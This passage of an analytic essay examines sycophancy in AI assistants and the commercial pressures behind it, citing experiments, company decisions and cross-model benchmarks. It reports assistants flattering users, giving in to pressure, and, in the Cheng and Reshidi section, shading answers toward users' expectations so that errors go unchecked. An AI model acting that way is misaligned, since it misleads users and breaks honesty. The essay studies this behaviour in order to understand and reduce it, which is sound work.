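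An AI company could use the same design to find out whether flattery wears off. It could give one group a flattering assistant for three months and compare their ratings each day with those of first-time users. If the long-term users rated it lower, they would have grown tired of it. The company could then switch everyone to a plainer version and see whether the long-term users left more often. It would have to turn off the assistant's memory during the experiment, or the two groups would also get different answers.

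Other companies have seen early results reverse. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collect examples of this.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | People spent less time on it | After a year, they spent more time than the comparison group |
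| Facebook removed some quality rules from its feed | After a month, people saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was up |
| Bing made its results worse on purpose | People put more effort into each search | They gradually came back less often |

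Facebook would have made the wrong choice in the notification test if it had judged by time spent in the first weeks. Instagram later avoided an early loss by using a model to find the people whose behaviour a notification would change. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

These examples are unusual, however. At the workshop on which Sigerson and colleagues based their paper, 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities largely agreed that long-term effects seldom reverse short-term ones. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts also thought published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories.

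But the experts' evidence comes from tests that companies chose to keep running. Companies usually stop a test early when the results are dramatic, and two months may be too short to reveal a reversal anyway. The experts also said reversals are more common in some areas, including changes to content quality. Sycophancy seems to belong there, since flattery, like clickbait, appeals to people immediately. But clickbait disappoints as soon as someone opens it, while bad advice may go unnoticed, so people might not use a sycophantic assistant any less even after two years.

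Short tests can also get the direction of an effect right but badly underestimate its size. The experts said that when a social media company changes how it ranks posts, the effect on daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the rest follows a curve like the one Google found, a test would pick up about 15% of the final effect after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. Subscriptions make the full effect harder to measure, since someone who pays monthly may not decide whether to stay until after the test ends.

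Short tests also overrepresent highly active users, because anyone who doesn't open the product during the test isn't counted. A one-week test of an assistant would include too many power users and heavy personal users. It would probably miss someone who now opens the assistant only once a month because the last version irritated them.

An annoyance may hardly matter to users, even over many years. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* summarises a nine-year experiment in which Facebook removed ads from some people's feeds. The researchers found no significant difference in how much people with and without ads valued Facebook. Flattery from AI assistants could be similar, in that many people complain about it but few would stop using an assistant because of it.

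### A better goal that is hard to measure

In 2018 Facebook promised, as OpenAI later did, to care less about how much time people spent on its product. It had begun showing fewer viral videos in late 2017, and Facebook (2018) said its changes had cut use by about 50 million hours a day. With 1.4 billion daily users, that is roughly two minutes each. Over the same quarter, its daily users in the United States and Canada fell from 185 million to 184 million, according to Computerworld.

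The company then changed its ranking more fundamentally. In January, Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's news feed, announced that it would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, expected time spent and some kinds of engagement to fall, but thought the change would be good for the business in the long run (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends over brands*).

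Facebook kept some users on the old ranking for comparison. The new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues say ranking changes seldom affect such broad measures enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. An AI company that promised to judge its assistant by users' well-being might therefore get no clear answer from most of its tests.

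Comments were also an unreliable sign of a worthwhile post, since people comment on things that make them angry. Leaked Facebook analyses showed that the political and health posts with the most engagement were often of low quality. In 2021 the company stopped using the likelihood of comments or shares as a reason to promote political posts.

OpenAI's new goal could go wrong in the same way. OpenAI can't directly observe whether someone got what they came for, so it has to rely on an indirect sign. If that sign is a grateful message at the end of the chat, a sycophantic assistant could score very well.

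Cunningham and colleagues recommend surveys about particular posts, and their reasons apply to assistants too. A company can survey a random sample of users, whereas thumbs-up ratings come only from people who choose to give them. The answers also depend on whether the survey asks if people like a post or if they think it is good for the world. OpenAI could ask a random sample of users whether advice they received a month earlier had been right, since users like the candle seller would know much more by then.

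### Leaving, staying put and changing the settings

A company finds out about dissatisfaction sooner when its users can leave easily. A Bing user can try another search engine in seconds, but someone who leaves Facebook gives up a place where their friends are. That may be one reason Facebook's weaker quality rules took so long to reduce activity. If so, a test of an assistant might have to run longer to detect unhappiness among heavy personal users than among programmers.

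Office and Final Cut customers could also do nothing and keep using the copy they had already bought, an option that Hirschman's exit and voice don't quite cover. Apple's decision to stop selling the old Final Cut was a problem for studios that needed more copies, but it didn't delete the program from anyone's computer. GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's computers, so users couldn't keep a copy, and OpenAI's decision to stop offering it affected them much more.

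Offering different versions of the product to different users would have helped in several of these cases. Microsoft offered a choice of characters, including a dog, a cat and a dull Office logo. It made a dolphin and a secretary only for the Japanese version, after its Japanese staff asked for characters that suited their market. The warmth formula would predict this, since Japan was a valuable segment that brought in nearly a third of Office's profits.

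Settings help few people, though. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at most a few percent of users use the controls over what they see, apart from choosing whom to follow. Meta found that only 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35% left them hidden when the company hid them by default. The two groups presumably had similar tastes, so the default accounts for most of the difference.

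That may help explain why Clippy failed despite having an off switch. Microsoft had provided the switch from the start, but most users and reviewers would have first seen the Assistant turned on. Judging by the same figures, a Candid or Efficient preset will probably reach only some of the people who would prefer it. Platforms can do better by asking users directly or making a control easier to find, and one platform increased participation tenfold this way.

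### How assistants differ

An assistant's sycophancy is harder to notice than bad search results or interruptions from Microsoft's Clippy, because it can change what people believe about their own situation. Cheng and colleagues observed this change after a single conversation. By contrast, large changes to the ranking of social media feeds have typically moved broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over months. These studies measured different things, but the difference is a reason not to assume that an assistant's effects on its users will be as small as those of feed ranking.

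The quality of an assistant's answers is also harder to check than the quality of a video. YouTube can rate a video once and apply the rating to every viewer. An assistant writes a new answer for each person, and whether that answer is sycophantic may depend on facts that only the user knows, such as what a relative actually said to them.

An AI company can give each group a different tone by changing a few sentences in the system prompt, so cost is a weak excuse for offering only one. Earlier software was harder to vary. Microsoft had to fit about two dozen animation sequences for its character into the limited memory of 1990s computers, and Apple would have had to maintain two video editors to satisfy everyone.

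The attachment some people feel to an AI assistant isn't entirely new. Microsoft designed the Office Assistant using research by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University, who found that people treat computers much as they treat other people. A few years after its release, students told Microsoft's Steven Sinofsky that they missed the dog, one of the Assistant's animated characters. Unlike current AI assistants, though, the dog couldn't learn about users' personal lives or talk with them for hours.

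## Whether competition between companies increases sycophancy

Office dominated its market when Microsoft introduced Clippy, so people who hated the paper clip had few alternatives. AI companies have strong rivals, and an annoyed user can switch to one by opening another browser tab. Competition usually helps customers by forcing companies to give them what they want, but many people also want AI assistants to tell them they are right.

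### The case for an arms race

People rate an assistant more highly when it takes their side, and they are more willing to return to it. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this. A company that makes its assistant franker than its rivals' therefore risks losing users, and a company that has promised to grow can't accept that loss for long. Cheng and colleagues write that there has been "little incentive for sycophancy to diminish".

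We can apply the warmth formula to agreement to see what competition adds. Suppose new rivals make every group of users twice as likely to leave when an assistant agrees more or less than they like. All the weights in the average double, so the most profitable level of agreement stays the same, but a company loses twice as much profit by departing from it. Competition therefore makes it more expensive for a company to act for users' own good by giving them less agreement than they want, even though it doesn't make them want more.

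Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in an announcement to all OpenAI employees in October 2025. According to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack, Turley wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

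GPT-5 was the safer version and pushed back against delusional thinking. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. In November, the company released the warmer GPT-5.1 and more presets.

This is the clearest public case of a company treating a more restrained assistant as a competitive problem, but it doesn't show that OpenAI chose to make ChatGPT more sycophantic. GPT-5 was both less sycophantic and colder than GPT-4o, so users may have missed GPT-4o's friendliness rather than its agreement. OpenAI could also have pursued its 5% goal with faster answers or new features. In the MIT study of memory, giving GPT-5.1 a profile of the user did not make it significantly more agreeable.

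OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong also defended the goal itself, telling the reporters that the company pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is often true, but HH's testers also came back more often.

### Do users want still more of it?

The argument for an arms race assumes that users would reward an assistant that agreed with them more than today's assistants do. The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this assumption on about 1,500 Americans in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much tax someone owes, or how to divide savings between a safe account and a fund.

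Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided alone, and in others they first talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The researchers had designed the baseline chatbot to resemble ChatGPT. The other version had instructions to help the participant "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The baseline was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

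Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with a baseline chatbot narrowed the gap between how much generous and stingy people gave by 0.22 standard deviations. People's answers also became more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed (82%) had expected sycophantic advice to push people further the way they already leaned and widen the gap. But even a chatbot that favours the user's side mentions some facts and objections the user hadn't considered. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

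After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. A few of these choices took effect, so participants had some reason to answer honestly. The researchers also randomly varied whether the chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o.

| Outcome | More sycophantic version, compared with baseline | GPT-5.2, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, on a five-point scale | −0.07 | +0.18 |
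| Enjoyment, on a five-point scale | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share wanting the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

Extra sycophancy didn't win the chatbot any customers. The 1.5-point drop is weak evidence that it lost some, because a difference of that size could be chance. A better model had a larger effect on all three outcomes, which suggests that a company would gain more by improving its model's abilities than by making it agree more.

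Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that existing assistants may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation they like best. This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that approval levelled off at their baseline version. If users have a bliss point, competition will push assistants towards it, whether they currently give more validation than users like or less.

However, the penalty for going past that point looks very small. The more sycophantic chatbot lost most of its influence on people's decisions, but its usefulness rating fell by only 0.07 points out of five. Users apparently noticed little of what they had lost. A company that accidentally made its assistant too agreeable might not learn of the mistake from its ratings.

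### No upward trend

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and counted the considerations for and against the user's leaning in each model's first reply. Every model gave more considerations for the leaning than against it. But sycophancy had not risen since 2024. The estimated trend was a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change.

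This is evidence against the idea that competition simply drives sycophancy up, since midway through that period Turley described competition as fiercer than ever. But after the April 2025 update, OpenAI began testing for sycophancy and penalising it in training, which could have cancelled out commercial pressure to increase it. The count also gives every model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it.

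Tests that examine only first replies may also miss sycophancy that appears later in a conversation. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and kept pressing for a favourable answer. When a model failed, the sentence that showed the failure most clearly was in its first reply only 6% of the time. Newer models could therefore have become better or worse at resisting pressure without any change in their first replies.

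The evidence on what users want has more specific limits. Participants were paid, many tasks rewarded a correct answer, and nobody had a long relationship with the chatbot. Someone who earns a bonus for calculating a tax bill correctly has little reason to want encouragement. By contrast, the people who preferred the affirming assistant in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues had been discussing personal topics.

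The two results are compatible. The affirming assistant competed with franker ones, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with an even more sycophantic one. People may want some validation but not unlimited amounts, and more of it after a breakup than when doing their taxes. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions closer to people's identity.

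Using several assistants may not help much either. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues that a person can get the benefits of a perfectly aligned AI from several imperfect ones if the companies' biases pull in different directions. In its example, a doctor consults models from rival drug makers. Each model favours its maker's drug, but the biases cancel out. Sycophancy doesn't cancel out in this way, because all 102 models leaned towards the user. Someone who asks five of them whether to quit their job may get their own opinion back from all five.

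### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

Even if users have all the agreement they want, companies may have another reason to supply it. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, describe a model in which nobody rewards agreement, but the most profitable assistant is sycophantic anyway. (This is the economist Xiaoyu Cheng, not the lead author of the experiments on quarrels.)

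Suppose a company advertises how well its assistant does at graduate-level mathematics, but the assistant is less reliable on tax and property. A user with a question about those subjects doesn't know this. The company competes for users who choose the assistant they think is best, so it wants every answer to look as reliable as its advertising suggests. It can't supervise every answer, but it can decide during training how the model turns its best estimate into a reply.

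If users never check the answers, an unreliable model has to exaggerate how far its answers depart from what users already believe, rather than agree with them, to pass for a reliable one. A reliable adviser has strong evidence, so its answers are often far from what the user expected, whereas an unreliable adviser has less evidence and should stay closer to the user's starting view.

The result changes when users check some answers more than others. Many people accept an answer that matches their expectations and look up one that surprises them. Checking tends to put the weaker model at a disadvantage because its answers are usually further from the truth, so it benefits from giving answers that people won't check.

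Suppose a user thinks their house is worth $500,000. The assistant's best estimate is $460,000, and the true value typically differs from that estimate by $50,000. If the assistant repeats the user's figure, the user has a 10% chance of paying for a valuation. That chance rises by one percentage point for every $10,000 between the user's figure and the one the assistant gives.

Cheng and Reshidi show that a company advertising almost perfect reliability should minimise the product of the chance of a check and the average squared gap between the answer and the truth. In units of $10,000, an honest answer has an average squared gap of 5² = 25. Moving the answer away from the best estimate increases this average by the square of the distance moved.

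| Answer | Chance of a check | Average squared gap | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450,000 | 15% | 25 + 1 = 26 | 3.90 |
| $460,000 (honest) | 14% | 25 | 3.50 |
| $470,000 | 13% | 25 + 1 = 26 | 3.38 |
| $480,000 | 12% | 25 + 4 = 29 | 3.48 |
| $500,000 (the user's own figure) | 10% | 25 + 16 = 41 | 4.10 |

The company does best if the assistant says $470,000. Moving the answer $10,000 towards the user's figure cuts the chance of a check by about 7% and increases the squared gap by only 4%. Repeating the user's figure would be worse for the company, because the occasional check would reveal a large error. If the user ordered a valuation 14% of the time whatever the answer, the honest figure would be the best one in the table for the company.

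When the advertised reliability is high but not close to perfect, the assistant's incentive to exaggerate also matters. In Cheng and Reshidi's main illustration, an assistant as good as advertised would put 97% of the weight on its own evidence and 3% on the user's prior view, but the actual assistant's evidence justifies a weight of only 30%. If nobody checks, its best policy is to exaggerate every departure from the user's view by a factor of about 1.8. If users check a quarter of all answers at random, the factor falls to 1.19. If they check surprising answers more often, up to the same quarter, the assistant shifts about 85% of its answers towards the user's view and exaggerates the rest.

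In this model, how a company competes affects how sycophantic its assistant is. Advertising greater reliability, for instance with a famous mathematical proof, makes each check of the assistant's answers more damaging on subjects where it is weaker, which makes sycophancy more widespread. Sycophancy disappears if the company improves the assistant on those subjects until it is nearly as good as advertised. Removing the reward for agreement from training would not remove the incentive for sycophancy.

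The model also suggests an untested reason why power users and mainstream users might need different things from a company. Programmers run their code whether or not the answer surprised them, which is close to checking at a constant rate. Someone asking for everyday advice is more likely to look up only what sounds wrong. If so, mainstream users' habits give a company more reason to shade its answers toward what they expect, even if they like flattery no more than power users do.

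Cheng and Reshidi's model is theoretical and makes the strong assumptions that users know the company's reporting policy and that checking an answer reveals the exact truth. It fits questions about house prices better than those about quarrels or religion. Anthropic found the most sycophancy in conversations about spirituality, where there is usually nothing to look up. Without checks, the assistant in the model would exaggerate rather than agree, so users' desire for validation seems a better explanation for sycophancy in these conversations.

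### Where the money comes from

The companies also earn money in different ways, which should give them different reasons to please users. Advertising creates the most direct incentive to keep people talking, because longer use means more chances to show an ad. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in the United States in early 2026, and promised that they wouldn't influence the answers. That promise addresses biased recommendations, but OpenAI still has a reason to prefer a personality that prolongs the conversation. Advertising also lets OpenAI earn money from the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who pay nothing.

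A subscriber pays the same fee for ten minutes of chat or ten hours, and heavy users cost more to serve. The company therefore needs subscribers to feel that the assistant is worth renewing. Sycophancy may increase renewals if it makes people feel understood, or reduce them if bad advice costs people money and they realise why. With more than 100 million subscribers, OpenAI would notice even a small effect on renewals.

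Companies that sell to businesses usually deal with a buyer who is not the person chatting. Anthropic, the main example, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). The research firm PitchBook (2026) puts the business share of that revenue at 80%. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that the company is not building an advertising network, and quotes an analyst who calls Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

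PitchBook describes retention at consumer AI companies as "behavioral rather than contractual". A consumer can leave after one irritating conversation, while a company with a contract has procurement staff, a budget and often its own tests. PitchBook conservatively estimates that Anthropic's existing business customers spend 40% more than they did a year before. Businesses have little reason to pay for flattery, especially when they are charged by the amount of text.

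Businesses can leave too. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April. It also reports that some customers were looking for cheaper models. If they leave over price, competition for their contracts puts little pressure on Claude to be more or less agreeable. But employees who use Claude all day may like being agreed with as much as anyone else, and their satisfaction can affect whether their employer renews.

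Revenue from business customers can also come indirectly from consumers. The companion app Replika once ran on OpenAI's models through the API. Many Replika users fell in love with their companions, and some were distraught when the app began charging for erotic messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff argued about whether to allow this, and that the two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

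Companies that make companion apps have the strongest reason to validate their users, because they sell attachment. They lose a little business when an assistant tells someone to spend the evening with friends. Companies that make general assistants have a smaller market for attachment. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would have been about 1.2 million people.

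### Comparing the assistants

If a company's main source of revenue determined how sycophantic its assistant was, Claude should be among the least sycophantic. Two recent sets of tests allow a rough comparison.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, collected 57,000 responses from four companies' models through consumer apps and APIs. One test used 1,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts in which Reddit voters had blamed the poster. A language model judged whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's account of events. The other test described 1,000 conflicts from both sides and counted how often a model told each party they were in the right.

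In 390 longer conversations, Pulipaka and colleagues counted how often a model gave in to pressure, overpraised the user or otherwise slanted its answer. The two teams tested different versions of each company's models.

| Assistant | Klem and Peters: consumer app | Klem and Peters: API | Pulipaka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% | 27.4% (GPT-6 Astra), 53.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
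| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% | 49.2% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% | 42.3% |
| Grok | – | – | 26.2% |

Claude is in the middle. Its app was more sycophantic than Gemini's and DeepSeek's, and it came fourth of eight models in the longer conversations. Grok, whose maker also sells a flirtatious companion, had the lowest rate in those conversations. OpenAI's two models differed by 26 percentage points, so differences in training can matter more than differences in business model. DeepSeek's rate may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers preferred scenarios its model had failed.

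The rankings also depend heavily on the test. Gemini had the least sycophantic app in one comparison and the most sycophantic model in the other. This is partly because Klem and Peters count gentle criticism and validation as sycophancy, though both can be ordinary kindness, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues score coldness separately. Grok did worst on coldness, failing 26.4% of the tests of whether it acknowledged people's feelings. No other model failed more than 5.5%.

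There are too few companies, and their rankings are too unstable, to conclude that business revenue makes an assistant franker. Comparing each company's app, which consumers use, with its API, which developers and businesses use, is more informative. ChatGPT and Claude were each about 18 points more sycophantic in the app, and Gemini was about 10 points more. This fits the idea that companies tune the consumer product to please consumers. Claude's gap was as large as ChatGPT's, even though Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

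DeepSeek was an exception, telling both sides of a conflict that they were right in 82.3% of cases through the API but only 43% in the app. Klem and Peters also describe an earlier study of overt praise in long conversations, in which GPT-4o flattered people more through the API than in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Klem and Peters can't tell which instructions or other features of the apps caused the gaps they found. But if the apps are usually more sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann's API-based survey of 102 models could have missed a rise in sycophancy in the apps.

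Sycophancy seems fairly easy to reduce, at least technically. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a system prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. It cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models they tested, from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra, without making them colder. They had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. A harsher prompt that stressed only accuracy reduced sycophancy further, but made every model fail more often to acknowledge people's feelings. A company that tried only the harsher prompt might reasonably conclude that honesty drives customers away.

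### Lawsuits and embarrassment

Sycophancy can also cost a company money. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. By November the company faced five wrongful death lawsuits. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It also began searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and introduced alerts for parents.

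It is harder to show that lawsuits made the default personality less sycophantic. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the Raines sued, and Turley declared the Code Orange two months later. Legal risk may have mattered more in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite the protests. But few people were using the model by then, so the company gave up very little.

Lawsuits also concern the most extreme harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A company can reduce its legal risk by detecting these conversations and handling them differently, as OpenAI did when it sent sensitive chats to another model. It can do this while leaving the assistant as agreeable as before for everyone else. Someone who quits a job to sell candles on an assistant's bad advice loses some income but would struggle to prove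 that the advice was the cause, so the case is unlikely to reach court.

Embarrassment discourages a wider range of behaviour. OpenAI withdrew HH within days because people ridiculed it, and Turley recalled thinking that the company had to solve the problem "frickin' quickly". But people could share HH's replies because they were absurd. The milder GG remained the default for months. People don't ridicule an assistant for moving a house valuation $10,000 towards the owner's hopes.

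A reputation for honesty would be worth more if customers could compare assistants before choosing one. Business buyers can run their own tests, but most consumers depend on published scores. Different tests currently rank the same companies in different orders, so a company can advertise whichever test ranks it first.
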